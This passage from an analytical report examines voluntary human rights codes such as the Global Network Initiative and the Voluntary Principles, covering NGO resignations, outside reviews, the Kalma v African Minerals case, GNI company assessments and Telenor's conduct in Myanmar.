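None of these reforms solved the problem EFF had described. The figures give only a range for the number of orders, but an assessor needs to know what the company did with them. The Global Network Initiative still listed legal limits on disclosure among the main difficulties when it reported on its 2015–2016 assessments. EFF had said it would stay out until there were "serious reforms", and its page on GNI still records that it left in 2013.

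### The NYU center and the word "compliance"

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights resigned from GNI over matters that GNI controlled. Its directors, Michael Posner and Sarah Labowitz, had taken part in the talks that created GNI. They resigned on 29 January 2016, after GNI's board agreed terms for admitting a group of telecoms companies. Seven of them (Millicom, Nokia, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, TeliaSonera and Vodafone) spent a year as observers before becoming full members in March 2017. Posner and Labowitz said in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (2016) that GNI had settled the terms before dealing with three problems of its own, and that the companies would have little reason to accept reforms once they had a deal.

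Their most serious complaint was about how GNI judged companies. Hoping to attract the telecoms companies, the board had voted in spring 2015 to remove the word "compliance" from GNI's principles and implementation documents. GNI would now assess whether a company was committed to the principles and "making a good-faith effort" to apply them. Posner and Labowitz replied that this was "not a meaningful standard", because they already assumed that every member was making such an effort.

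They were right that the standard was weak, but it was older than they implied. GNI's board had already used good faith as its measure in January 2014, under the headline that called the three companies "Compliant". The board's vote therefore changed the name of GNI's judgement more than how GNI reached it. GNI's *Accountability, Policy & Learning Framework* still uses the old word, describing assessments of each company's "compliance".

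GNI could have set a stricter test, but it would have had to rewrite parts of the standard first. Many of the rules leave decisions to the company, such as whether a case is important enough to fight in court, so an assessor cannot simply mark them as met or not met. An assessor can do that for more definite rules, such as asking governments to put demands in writing or telling users why a page was blocked. GNI could have judged compliance with the definite rules and good faith on the rest, without waiting for any change in the law.

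The second complaint was about money. GNI wanted to lobby governments, assess companies and teach members good practice on an annual budget of under $1 million. Posner and Labowitz thought the assessments were too expensive for companies and not credible to the public, and wanted GNI to build up its own staff instead of relying on outside firms. That would have needed a much larger budget, but GNI was admitting some of the world's largest telecoms companies at what Posner and Labowitz called a "deeply discounted rate" compared with the founders' contributions, with no agreement on later fees.

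The third complaint was that members did not agree on what GNI was for. In *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), Posner and Labowitz wrote that members differed even on what could reasonably be expected of a company when a government demands data or censorship. Outsiders cannot easily check this because it rests on private consultations. But it fits the other two complaints, since members who disagree about an organisation's purpose are unlikely to pay to expand it or accept a tougher test.

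They proposed admitting the telecoms companies as observers for 2016 and using the year to settle the terms of full membership.

The Global Network Initiative (2016) argued that the deal would bring its principles to hundreds of millions more users, and said that the observers would face the same assessments once they became full members. Arvind Ganesan of Human Rights Watch welcomed the deal. So did Access Now, which thought that closer ties would help the companies resist governments, but regretted that AT&T, the only American company in the group, had stayed out. The board had also just carried out its own review and, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Strategic Review*, had approved changes to GNI's assessments and fundraising in February 2015, so other members may have felt that the argument was over.

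Phone companies can shut down a country's network or give the police direct access to it, so a code on government demands that left them out would have missed some of the worst cases. But the companies had the most reason to accept tougher terms before they joined, and GNI gave up that leverage when it admitted them.

### What leaving cost

Measured by membership, the codes hardly suffered. In the year from March 2014, the Voluntary Principles had nine governments, 28 companies and ten NGOs, according to a British government leaflet on the Voluntary Principles Initiative. Each number was higher than in 2010. GNI kept Human Rights Watch, Human Rights First and the Center for Democracy & Technology, and the seven telecoms companies became full members after their year as observers.

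The departures left the codes with less expertise and fewer members willing to complain. Oxfam had brought the complaint against Newmont. Only members can raise a concern, so a villager with a grievance against a mining company now had two fewer large organisations to ask for help. GNI lost some of the best technical critics of surveillance when it most needed them. In July 2016 it also lost Human Rights in China, a founding member that knew China, where Yahoo's disclosure about Shi Tao had prompted the effort that became GNI. In *HRIC Resigns Global Network Initiative Membership* (2016), the group praised GNI's policy work and said it would put its resources into other ways of dealing with China's demands.

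The groups that left gave up access or influence but could speak more freely. Oxfam and Amnesty could no longer read companies' reports to the Voluntary Principles or question the companies about verification. EFF could no longer see GNI's confidential assessments, and the NYU center had no further say in the telecoms terms it objected to. But Oxfam and Amnesty no longer sat in meetings they could not quote from, and EFF could share what it knew under its own name and with its own caveats.

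Resigning won the groups few of the changes they had asked for. The verification frameworks came two years after Oxfam and Amnesty left. The departures may have sped up the frameworks, but some members had been asking for a way to assure outsiders since 2012, and companies still did not have to accept an outside assessor. GNI went ahead with the telecoms deal, and its *Assessment Toolkit* (2025) still uses the good-faith test. The largest concession of the period, the right to publish figures on secret orders, came from the US government after companies sued it.

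## 2011 to 2020: what outside reviews found

The human rights groups that resigned complained that outsiders could not check whether companies followed the codes. Outside reviewers looked at whether companies had changed their procedures and whether fewer people came to harm. They found a good deal of evidence about procedures but very little about harm.

### Forty codes in one review

The broadest review is *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, which MSI Integrity published in July 2020 after ten years of work on the subject. It covers the forty codes that were controlled by more than one group, such as industry and civil society, and that set standards for their members which applied in more than one country and affected human rights. The 2017 survey had covered 45, but MSI Integrity later removed five for consistency, according to its *Standard-Setting MSIs*. The forty include the Voluntary Principles,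 EITI, GNI and the private security code. However, more than half cover farms, forests, fisheries and consumer goods, and GNI is the only one specific to the technology industry.

For the 2020 review of forty codes, MSI Integrity's staff listed the patterns they had noticed over the decade and checked them against the published rules and reports of a sample of codes. They dropped or reworded any pattern that did not hold widely. They also invited the organisations running all forty codes to review the data about themselves, and 21 replied. The review did not score the codes. MSI Integrity had built an evaluation tool with more than 400 indicators and tried it on ten well-known codes, including EITI, GNI and the Voluntary Principles, but collecting and checking the data took 100 to 150 hours per code, and it did not have the resources to do this for all forty.

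This method works well for finding weaknesses that most codes share, but it would miss a strength that only two or three have. MSI Integrity acknowledges that a code may work better or worse in practice than its documents suggest. The samples also differed from subject to subject, which matters when applying the findings to dealings with governments.

| Subject | Sample | Main result | Codes on dealings with governments in the sample |
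|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The 10 oldest and 10 newest codes | 9 of the 18 codes that monitor members publish the reports | GNI, private security code |
| Complaints | All 40 codes | 27 have a grievance mechanism | All four |
| Impact | The 20 oldest codes | 5 had measured their effects on people directly in the previous five years | Voluntary Principles, EITI |

The governance figures were the same as in 2017. Few governing bodies included people affected by the industry, and those people were not a majority on any of them.

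None of the 20 codes had monitoring rules that dealt with all the main reasons a person might not speak freely to an inspector, such as fear of reprisals or an inspector who doesn't know the local language. Most did not require unannounced visits. GNI's assessors do not have to interview any users. In 2012 a fire killed nearly 300 workers at a Pakistani factory that had passed an inspection three weeks earlier under Social Accountability International, one of the forty codes. Eighteen of the 20 codes could suspend or expel a member. Twelve of those allowed an appeal, but only three of the 12 set a deadline for deciding it.

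The complaints figures are higher than in 2017, when MSI Integrity found a complaints process at only 40% of codes, but the two surveys probably counted different things. Three of the 27 mechanisms, including the Voluntary Principles' own, accept complaints only from members. Of the other 24 codes, six require their members to tell people that the mechanism exists, ten explain it in a language other than English, and five accept spoken complaints. MSI Integrity also worked with local groups in Cameroon, Nigeria and the Philippines to ask the people codes are meant to help about their experience. Four of the six codes in that fieldwork took complaints directly, but only people covered by Fairtrade knew they could complain.

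GNI has promised a complaints mechanism since 2010 but leaves its members to handle complaints, and their procedures vary a good deal. Ranking Digital Rights, a project that scores technology companies, gave two GNI members, Telefónica and Vodafone, its highest marks for handling complaints and placed two others, Google and Facebook, near the bottom.

Eight of the 20 oldest codes had published a study in the previous five years that discussed their effects on people. The Voluntary Principles and EITI were not among the eight. Five of the eight studies measured the effects directly, for example by interviewing workers, and their results were mixed or slight. Thirteen of the 20 codes nonetheless had a web page about their impact, and several of these pages prominently featured figures such as the number of farms certified.

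MSI Integrity concluded that the "grand experiment" had failed and that codes do not hold companies accountable, protect people from abuse or get victims a remedy. It blamed the codes' design, which gives the people at risk little say and lets companies control the parts that could hurt the companies themselves, such as detecting abuse and compensating victims. A code can therefore do some good while a company wants to change, but very little after that. MSI Integrity still valued codes as places to learn and build trust, but wanted governments to pass laws instead of accepting membership as proof of due diligence. Its director, Amelia Evans, told the Guardian that codes may not have been designed to fail but "were destined to fail", as quoted in *Clinic-incubated org documents systemic failure of business and human rights tool*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

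The figures strongly support part of this conclusion. The administrators of a code will learn little about what happens to villagers if they never interview them or take their complaints. But MSI Integrity's own summary of the evidence was that little is known about impact, which is different from finding that the codes failed. If nobody has measured whether the Voluntary Principles reduced shootings, they may have reduced them a lot or not at all.

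### Freeman's reply

Bennett Freeman, who led the drafting of the Voluntary Principles and co-founded GNI, responded that it was premature to declare the codes unfit. He was writing in a blog series run jointly by MSI Integrity and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. He had a stake in the codes, having also sat on the boards of EITI and the Fair Labor Association, which has a code for clothing factories and farms. But he also knew what each code had set out to do.

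Freeman's main argument is that the codes should be judged against a different standard. The founders meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act, and nobody expected a code to replace a law. Each of the four codes he helped to run had a limited purpose. In the late 1990s the problems looked intractable, and most of the people whom the codes brought together had never met. A fair test would therefore compare the Voluntary Principles with what oil companies and armies would have done without them, not with a good, well-enforced law, because no such law was on offer. MSI Integrity faulted the codes for failing to close the gap that absent governments had left, but Freeman says the codes aimed to fill only part of it.

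Freeman also argues that the codes oblige companies to show their work to NGOs that can question them, which few companies did before. In his view, the UN Guiding Principles, which came later, set a minimum standard for a system in which the codes were already essential parts. He also wants laws, lawsuits, trade unions and investor pressure, so his disagreement with MSI Integrity is about whether to keep and improve the codes. He notes that it is hard to demonstrate "rights not violated (or lives saved)".

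He concedes that the Voluntary Principles had too little outside transparency and accountability, and that governments had periodically harassed the anti-corruption activists on whom EITI depends. He also concedes that people thought GNI defended free expression and privacy online in general, although its assessments cover only government demands. He adds that all four codes began in rich countries, with too little participation from the countries where the harm occurred.

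The two sides differ most sharply over whether a code makes a law less likely. MSI Integrity points to the Global Online Freedom Act, a bill proposed in Congress after the 2006 hearing on internet companies in China. Once GNI existed, the bill's sponsors added a safe harbour for companies that belonged to a group of that kind. The American oil industry had likewise cited EITI as an argument against a disclosure rule. Neither example is conclusive, since Congress might have rejected both measures anyway, but both show that companies and legislators sometimes treat a code as a substitute for a law, whatever its founders intended.

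Two other replies help show how widely the verdict applies. A commentary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *MSIs and the search to cure the global governance gap* called the review very helpful but argued that it could have done more to separate codes on supply chains from codes that engage governments. The objection is fair because most outside research on codes concerns farms and forests. ISEAL, an association of sustainability codes, maintained in its *Response to MSI Integrity report* that sustainability standards do have good effects, including on farm profits and tree cover. It accepted that such standards can achieve only so much on their own with very complex issues such as human rights, and the codes on dealings with governments are almost entirely about human rights.

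### What researchers learned about single codes

EITI has attracted the most outside research of the four. It tried to show its value by comparing its member countries' average scores on measures such as foreign investment, human development and perceived corruption with those of the rest of the world. In 2011 outside evaluators rejected this approach, since a country's score can rise for many reasons unrelated to publishing oil revenues. A later review of 50 studies, which MSI Integrity summarises, credited EITI with spreading the idea that governments should publish these figures and with making publication routine, but found a gap in the evidence on whether corruption or poverty fell as a result. A 2018 review for a group of donors looked for studies of whether citizens had used such disclosures to hold their governments to account, and found none that addressed this directly.

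GNI is harder to study than the Fair Labor Association because the people it protects seldom know that anything has happened to them. Both organizations began after scandals involving well-known American companies, and both need a two-thirds majority and support from every member group to expel a company. But the Fair Labor Association can send someone to a factory, ask the workers about their hours and publish the results. It also accepts complaints from outsiders. In 2019 it published a pilot study of hazelnut farms in Turkey, based partly on interviews with workers. The study found fewer children working where companies had set up summer schools than where they had not, but training on wages and working hours had not yet produced the intended results. GNI cannot run a similar study of email users whose data the police have requested, because the provider may not be allowed to tell them.

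Better access does not make a code reliable. The Fair Labor Association audits only about 5% of a company's main suppliers, and in 2016 a journalist found labour violations at a factory in Vietnam that it covered. In the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Mapping the Landscape of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, Dorothée Baumann-Pauly and Justine Nolan looked at the 2017 directory of codes and judged that few were equipped to fill the gaps governments had left.

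The Democratic Republic of Congo is a severe test for the Voluntary Principles. Political scientists had argued that companies keep voluntary promises mainly when a government could otherwise impose something stricter, a threat they call the "shadow of hierarchy". Börzel and Hönke (2011), in *From Compliance to Practice*, studied mining companies in Congo, where that threat hardly exists because the state has neither the will nor the capacity to make companies comply and often disregards human rights itself. If a company follows the principles there anyway, the pressure must come from elsewhere, such as investors, campaigners or its home government. That pressure would fall mainly on large Western companies, which are the ones that joined, and would do little for villagers living next to a mine whose owner doesn't face it.

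Their title also draws a useful distinction between compliance and practice. A manager who reports a human rights course for the local police has complied with the principles, but what matters to the people nearby is what the police do when the company next calls them out to remove trespassers. Twelve years later, Search for Common Ground (2023), a peacebuilding organisation that works on the principles in Congo, still listed human rights violations and tension between communities and mining companies among the mining sector's main problems. This doesn't show that the principles had no effect, because nobody knows how bad things would have been without them.

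Members of the Voluntary Principles had long been more confident. When Reuters Events reviewed the initiative in its 13th year, the mining companies all insisted that they had made huge progress, while allegations of abuse continued at their industry's sites. Both could be true if companies judge progress by their policies and campaigners judge it by injuries. RAID (2023), a British group that investigates corporate abuse, makes the more serious charge that companies can exonerate themselves after an abuse while following the steps in the principles. After a shooting, for instance, a company can produce its training records and its letter to the ministry, which make it look careful whether or not anyone compensates the victims.

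The code for private security firms relies on certification, and the closest evidence comes from factories, where companies also pay auditors to check them against a standard. One study that MSI Integrity cites covered Nike's ratings of more than 800 factories in 51 countries over seven years. It found that monitoring alone was not producing large or lasting improvements. Another examined factory audits from 2003 to 2010 and found no statistically significant link between auditing and better conditions. Other studies find gains in what an inspector can see, such as safety equipment, but not in matters such as discrimination. Security firms may be harder to audit than factories, because an auditor can find a factory's workers in the building, but the people a guard injures may be passers-by whom nobody has listed.

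### Kalma v African Minerals

One court case examined a single site more closely than any of these reviews. African Minerals, whose head office was in London, owned an iron ore mine in Sierra Leone. Simmons & Simmons' *Mass torts and corporate liability for public security forces* (2018) describes how police committed serious abuses during disputes between the company and local people, and how 142 Sierra Leoneans sued the company in England. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK appeals court rules African Minerals cannot be held liable* lists beatings, shootings, robbery, sexual assault and one death among the incidents.

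The trial in *Kalma & Ors v African Minerals Ltd & Ors* (2018) opened in the High Court in late January 2018 and ran for more than four weeks. On 19 December, Mr Justice Turner rejected all the claims. The claimants had argued that the company was liable for the Sierra Leonean police as an employer is for its staff. Turner held that the relationship was nothing like employment, as JD Supra's *Mining company not liable for unlawful acts of Sierra Leonean police* explains. The claimants also argued that the company and the police shared an unlawful plan. Turner found that the company had neither told the police to use unlawful means nor intended them to, according to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal denies liability of UK mining company*.

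Turner considered the Voluntary Principles when he ruled on the negligence claim. To win on negligence in England, a claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the harm. Turner found that the company owed the villagers no duty to prevent the police from attacking them, but that if it had owed one, it would have breached it in at least some respects. He measured the company's conduct against the Voluntary Principles, which he called "recognised minimum standards". The company had failed to assess the security risks and set up controls on its work with the police, as it should have done.

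The claimants lost again in the Court of Appeal in 2020. White & Case, in *Court of Appeal confirms no liability for UK mining company*, reads the decision as a sign of how unwilling English courts are to make companies prevent harm by others. A company may support the local police without necessarily becoming liable for what they later do. Drimmer (2020), in *UK Court of Appeals Holds Company Not Liable*, added that the ruling should reassure businesses that publicly commit to the Voluntary Principles, since claimants in many lawsuits had tried to turn such commitments into legal duties. The initiative published his analysis on its website.

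The code's legal weight is therefore limited to helping a judge decide how a careful company would have behaved. Committing to it does not by itself create a duty to the people outside the gate. A claimant who established a duty by another route might then use the Voluntary Principles to show a breach. This would probably be easier against a company that directed the violence or employed the guards itself. The 142 claimants obtained a finding that the company had fallen below minimum standards, but it brought them no damages.

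The ruling also gives companies less reason to resist independent checks for fear of lawsuits. In England, a claimant suing a company over police violence cannot win by citing a report that it neglected the Voluntary Principles unless they first show that the company owed a duty. American and other courts may take a different view.

The judgment is in some ways better evidence about the code than members' reports, because lawyers for the injured people could cross-examine the company's witnesses and the judge had no stake in the initiative's reputation. According to Afronomicslaw, a forum for scholars of international economic law and Africa, it is also one of the few cases about alleged corporate abuse in poorer countries that a Western court has decided on the merits. But people sue over sites where something has gone badly wrong, so a researcher who read only judgments would conclude that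 the Voluntary Principles never work. Reading only the initiative's summaries of good practice might give the impression that they usually do.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

Freeman's circumstantial case for the Voluntary Principles was that members' sites had become safer and were safer than other companies' sites. The invented figures below show how both could be true even if the code did nothing. They give shootings per 100 sites per year in a country where a civil war ends between the two dates and violence halves everywhere.

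| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies' sites | 20 | 10 |
| Other companies' sites | 50 | 25 |

A member can truthfully report that shootings at its sites have halved and that its sites are now much safer than those of its rivals. But members' sites were safer to begin with, perhaps because larger companies can afford better security, and other sites improved at the same rate, so neither fact shows that the code worked. To measure the code's effect, a researcher would have to compare the change in each group, which requires figures from companies that never joined and have no reason to supply them.

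Even that comparison can mislead, because companies choose when to join. A new chief executive who is worried about violence may replace the head of security, move the soldiers further from the village and sign up to the Voluntary Principles in the same year. If the site then gets safer, it might have done so without the code. The comparison can also understate the code's effect, because soldiers who took a member's training course may later guard a non-member's mine and behave better there.

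Shootings are also rare, which makes it hard to separate the code's effect from chance. At ten shootings per 100 sites per year, 50 member sites would have about 25 in five years, or about 20 if the code prevented one in five. But a count of 25 rare events typically varies by about five either way through chance alone (roughly the square root of the count). Even perfect records from 50 sites over five years would therefore not reliably show whether the code had prevented one in five shootings or none.

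The records are also flawed. A company that takes the principles seriously begins logging incidents it used to ignore, so its reported total may rise in the same year its guards start to behave better. A researcher relying on company logs would mistake the improvement for a failure.

Research on farm codes shows that better studies are possible. The Rainforest Alliance compared 13 newly certified banana plantations in Colombia with 16 uncertified ones in the same region. Wages were slightly higher on the certified plantations, but part of the gap came from whether workers had permanent contracts. A 2017 review of research on certified farming, also cited by MSI Integrity, found that producers earned more from certified crops but that workers' wages were 13% lower than on uncertified farms, which crop prices alone would not have shown. Members of the Voluntary Principles could similarly introduce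 guard training at their sites in random order. Researchers could then count injuries from clinic records or village interviews, so that the result did not depend on what the company chose to record.

Prevented harm is easier to document when governments demand data than when soldiers might shoot. When soldiers decide not to shoot a villager, nobody files a report. But when a company rejects a police request for a customer's messages, it has the request, its reply and the date. These record the harm it prevented, unless the police later get the messages some other way. GNI's assessors can read such files if the company agrees to include the case and does not withhold the papers on legal or commercial grounds.

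## 2013 to 2026: what later GNI assessments found, and why telecoms companies left

Outside assessors have read companies' files on government demands for the Global Network Initiative (GNI) since its 2013/14 assessment cycle. When GNI published its *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014), it knew of no earlier assessments that had reviewed such cases. GNI counts 2013/14 as its first cycle, excluding the 2011–12 review of internal systems. It has completed four cycles and is partway through a fifth.

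| Cycle | Companies | New since the previous cycle | Gone since the previous cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013/14 | 3 | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo | |
| 2015/16 | 5 | Facebook, LinkedIn | None |
| 2018/19 | 11 | Millicom, Nokia, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, Telia, Vodafone | LinkedIn, which Microsoft had bought |
| 2021/22 | 11 | BT, Ericsson | Millicom, Telefónica |
| Fifth, from 2024 | 15 due, 6 finished in 2025 | Cloudflare, Frontiir, MTN, Verizon, Wikimedia, Zoom | BT, Vodafone |

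The last row uses the list of companies that the Global Network Initiative expected to assess when it trained assessors for the cycle in June 2024.

### Whether any company has failed

As far as GNI's public record shows, no company has ever failed an assessment. The board judged 30 company assessments in the four completed cycles and made a good-faith finding each time. GNI announced the most recent full set of findings in *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). It has not announced an adverse finding for any of the six companies that finished their assessments in 2025.

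One reason for this record is that a company that expects to fail can stay out or resign. The standard is also easy to meet, because a company that has hired human rights staff or rewritten a policy since its last assessment can nearly always show some improvement. Some of the board members who vote also have an interest in leniency. In 2021/22, ten of the 22 came from companies, most of which would face the same vote. The company under review leaves the room, but the vote is confidential, so the public cannot tell whether a finding was unanimous or narrow.

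The Global Network Initiative's public report on the 2021/22 cycle, *The GNI Principles at Work*, defends the standard by arguing that a definitive rating would soon be out of date, since technology and law keep changing. This is a reasonable argument against a permanent grade, but a weaker one against telling a company that it fell short during the two years an assessment covers. Because all 30 findings were favourable, users cannot tell from them which members are careful and which are careless.

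### What assessors asked companies to change

The recommendations are more useful than the findings. In 2018/19 the board made five recommendations to four of the 11 companies, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles*. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, reports that the assessors' own recommendations dealt with governance, due diligence and transparency, and that several were for companies to prepare better for future assessments. The assessments covered the two years to July 2018, but the telecoms and equipment companies had joined only in March 2017, so the assessors had 15 months of their conduct to examine. GNI published the results in April 2020, according to its *2018/2019 Company Assessments*.

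The next assessors had to check how companies had responded to earlier advice. They found that the French operator Orange had added more information and some case examples to its transparency report. Its Swedish counterpart Telia had clarified who was responsible for what and strengthened its procedure for passing difficult demands up to senior managers. Nokia, which had been advised to look at how new technologies affect human rights, had set up a working group on "Responsible AI" and begun to screen what its research teams produced. This is decent evidence that assessments change companies' procedures, but the Global Network Initiative published only some of the recommendations, so advice that a company ignored may not appear.

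The 2021/22 assessors held 114 interviews and examined 88 cases, about eight per company. Sixty-eight of the cases followed suggestions from GNI's NGOs, investors and academics, an improvement on 2013/14, when the companies had proposed the cases themselves. Of the 88, 39 concerned a specific government request and 44 concerned broader matters, such as a company's due diligence or how it lobbies governments.

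All the assessors told the board that they had seen enough to do their work. When a company could not hand over a document, they sometimes read it on an employee's screen or interviewed a senior manager instead. US secrecy rules still limited what companies could disclose about national security orders, the problem that had led the Electronic Frontier Foundation to leave in 2013.

GNI also states that the assessment "does not judge how a company handled any individual case". The cases only show whether the company used its procedures. Even if a disclosure put someone in prison, an assessor could correctly report that the system worked, as long as staff had followed each step.

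Nokia's assessment bears most directly on sales to governments. Nokia makes network equipment and rarely holds subscribers' data, so the main risk is that a customer will misuse its products. It therefore reviews human rights as part of approving each sale:

1. Staff provide information on the customer, the country and the product.
2. The head of human rights or a company lawyer reviews it.
3. The hardest cases go to an advisory panel or to a council that includes senior executives.

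These reviewers do not consider the revenue from the sale. Nokia will supply the interception functions that phone operators may be legally required to have, as long as those functions follow recognised standards. It refuses any work on storing or analysing intercepted communications.

The assessors praised the process but noticed that staff settled many concerns informally beforehand, which could leave gaps in the documentation. They recommended that Nokia consider a formal policy on recording its decisions, and that it review a selection of past ones at least once a year to find what it had missed. So outsiders can examine how a company vets its sales and give it sensible advice. But Nokia drew its own line between intercepting calls and analysing them, and another equipment maker could draw it elsewhere and still belong to GNI.

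### The companies assessed in 2025, and AI

GNI counted three assessments in 2024 but now dates the first of the fifth cycle to 2025, probably because the companies completed the process that year. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026), written for GNI, describes the findings of the assessments of Verizon, MTN, Wikimedia, Google, Meta and Zoom.

The long-standing members had built human rights oversight into senior management. Google has linked its human rights council to the body that oversees compliance across the company. At Meta, two senior executives share oversight, and staff can take difficult issues up to the chief executive. Verizon, which was new to assessment, requires specialist legal review of high-risk demands in its international business.

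The other newcomers received more basic advice. Zoom received a recommendation to create a dedicated human rights function under a senior manager, which all 11 companies in the previous cycle already had. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, needed written procedures so that it would respond consistently to different governments.

MTN, a South African phone company with networks in many African countries, was advised to simplify its "playbook" on digital human rights and adapt it for regional staff who are not experts. This matters because an official who wants a network switched off is likely to call the local office first.

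The assessments also covered how companies manage the risks of AI and respond to government action on it. Zoom, for example, carries out privacy impact assessments on its AI features. If software summarises every meeting, police can later demand a document that would not otherwise exist. An assessment can lead the company to delete the summaries sooner or let customers switch the feature off.

It helps much less when the government is the customer. If a ministry buys an AI system to search through intercepted messages, the people at risk may have no account with the company, and the ministry already has their data. Someone would have to review the sale itself, as Nokia does. GNI's members include three large AI developers, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 15 companies due for assessment in this cycle.

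GNI published the 2025 results in November 2026. It will report in 2027 on the companies assessed in 2026, which include Microsoft, Nokia, Ericsson and Cloudflare.

### Why phone companies are in a harder position

According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global Network Initiative and Telecommunications Industry Dialogue join forces*, the seven companies that joined GNI in 2017 came from the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue. Phone operators and equipment makers had launched this group in 2013 to agree their own principles on privacy and free expression. By the Centre's count, the seven had more than 1.5 billion customers in over 120 countries.

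GNI had written its rules with email and search companies in mind. Such companies can often serve a country from abroad, and may have no local office for police to visit with an unreasonable demand. A phone company needs a government licence, masts and cables on the ground, and local employees to maintain them. It cannot move any of these when the government changes. Samantha Ndiwalana, who writes for Ranking Digital Rights, a project that scores technology companies, reports in *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands* that companies argue refusing an order would put their employees or equipment at risk.

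Governments use this dependence to shut down networks. Access Now and its partners counted a record 313 shutdowns in 2025, up from 296 in 2024. Operators nearly always carry them out. Under GNI's rules, a company should ask for the order in writing, but officials often avoid putting orders on paper, and some governments have falsely blamed technical faults for shutdowns they had ordered. None of the 12 operators in the 2026 ranking reported any informal censorship demands.

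Ndiwalana is sceptical of the companies' defence. Local law may force an operator to obey, but that does not explain why it fails to publish who issued an order or whether it told its users. That argument is good where the law allows disclosure. Only three of the 12 operators (MTN, Telefónica and Telenor) publish how many shutdown demands they receive, and the law probably does not prevent all of the other nine from doing so everywhere they work. In some countries, though, the authorities that give the order can also forbid the company to mention it.

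### Telenor in Myanmar

When the army seized power in Myanmar on 1 February 2021, the Norwegian operator Telenor owned one of the country's main mobile networks outright. For the next two weeks it published the orders it received, including one to block Facebook. On 14 February it announced that it could no longer disclose them.

In July 2021 Telenor agreed to sell the business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. Telenor later explained that the authorities were pressing it to activate interception equipment, which would have breached European sanctions. The sale went through in March 2022.

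GNI was assessing Telenor at about the same time. The assessment covered October 2019 to October 2021, including the first eight months of military rule in Myanmar, and the board found Telenor was making a good-faith effort. GNI's public summary describes Telenor's manual for handling government requests, which follows GNI's rules closely. The assessors praised Telenor for working with other companies and outside groups on hard human rights problems. They also recommended more discussion of sanctions and of how to leave a conflict zone responsibly, which suggests they had Myanmar in mind.

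The summary does not mention that Telenor had complied with the junta's demands for call logs and location data on suspected political opponents. This became public in 2026, when Telenor admitted it in response to legal action. According to Ndiwalana, activists claim that sharing this data led to arrests and executions.

The full reports are confidential, so GNI's board may have known more than it published. Even if it knew everything, the finding might have been the same. Suppose an officer sends a written order, valid under the junta's laws, for the calls and location of one phone number. Staff check that the order is narrow and properly signed, then hand over the records. They have followed the manual, as Yahoo's staff might have done with a proper order for Shi Tao's account.

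Yahoo could have kept its users' records outside China, but a phone company has to track roughly where each phone is to connect calls. Telenor could not protect people by leaving, because the buyer took over the network and its customers. Refusing outright might have put its local employees in danger. The best chance to protect people was before the coup, by keeping fewer records for less time, though the law may have limited that too.

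Telenor was more open than most operators. It publishes yearly figures on government requests and a guide to each country's laws. But it publishes only what local law permits, so in Myanmar the army could decide how much Telenor's customers learned.

The legal action succeeded where the code had not because Telenor's parent company is in Norway, where campaigners could use the courts and other official channels. Ndiwalana contrasts this with an internet provider based in Myanmar that works under the new regime. The provider denied reports that it had bought censorship and surveillance technology, and nobody had a legal way to test the denial. Even in Norway, the admission came about five years after the coup, too late to warn anyone whose records the army had requested.

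Telenor is due for another assessment in the current cycle, and GNI's NGOs can ask for a Myanmar case. GNI is well placed to examine one. Its chair, Vicky Bowman, has long worked with GNI on digital rights in the country, and its accountability manager used to work with Telenor, according to the *GNI Annual Report 2024*. The manager's past work with Telenor is also a good reason for someone else to handle the company's file.

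### The companies that left

Four of the operators that Ranking Digital Rights scores (MTN, Orange, Telenor and Vodafone) belonged to GNI in 2022. Ndiwalana now counts only Orange and Telenor as active members. GNI's lists suggest that other companies left too. Millicom and Telefónica were in the 2018/19 cycle but not the next one. BT was first assessed in 2021/22 but, like Vodafone, was not on the list for the fifth cycle.

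Ranking Digital Rights criticises the companies for leaving but gives no explanation from any of them. Cost is one possible reason, as each company pays for its own assessment. New laws may also have made the code seem redundant. Ranking Digital Rights' *Vodafone Group Plc* describes years of restructuring and the growing stake of e&, a telecoms company backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates. By December 2025, e& held 16.6% of Vodafone. The British government ordered Vodafone to set up a national security committee because of concerns about that stake, but there is no evidence that the stake had anything to do with Vodafone leaving GNI.

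Vodafone fell from second to fifth place in the 2026 ranking, with a score of 39 out of 100. Part of the fall was automatic, because Ranking Digital Rights gives credit for belonging to a body like GNI. Vodafone also disclosed less. It no longer explains the legal basis on which it may comply with censorship demands or gives examples of how it applies its policy. It still promises to resist demands it considers inappropriate or overbroad.

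A company can leave GNI and still be more transparent than its peers. Telefónica, which had left by 2022, came first in the same ranking, although Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* notes a slight decline in its transparency. The scores measure what companies publish, and Telefónica can publish its policies without GNI. But it no longer has an outside assessor who reads its files, or NGOs that can question it about them in confidence.

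MTN's membership status is unclear. GNI reports that MTN, as a member, completed its first assessment in 2025, while Ndiwalana writes in 2026 that it is no longer an active member. Both can be right if MTN left after the assessment. GNI had 106 members in 2024, and according to *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026), 19 more joined in 2025, bringing the total to 125. These figures imply that no members left in 2025, unless GNI counted differently in the two years. So MTN probably left in 2026, possibly before GNI published anything about its assessment.

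MTN also shows how a company can leave an important country out of its reporting. It owns 49% of Irancell, an Iranian operator, and argues that a minority stake does not let it influence management decisions. Under GNI's rules, companies need only make "best efforts" in such businesses. MTN's first transparency report showed that Iran made far more demands for user data than any other country. MTN later replaced that report with one that omitted the Iranian figures.

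### Who belongs now

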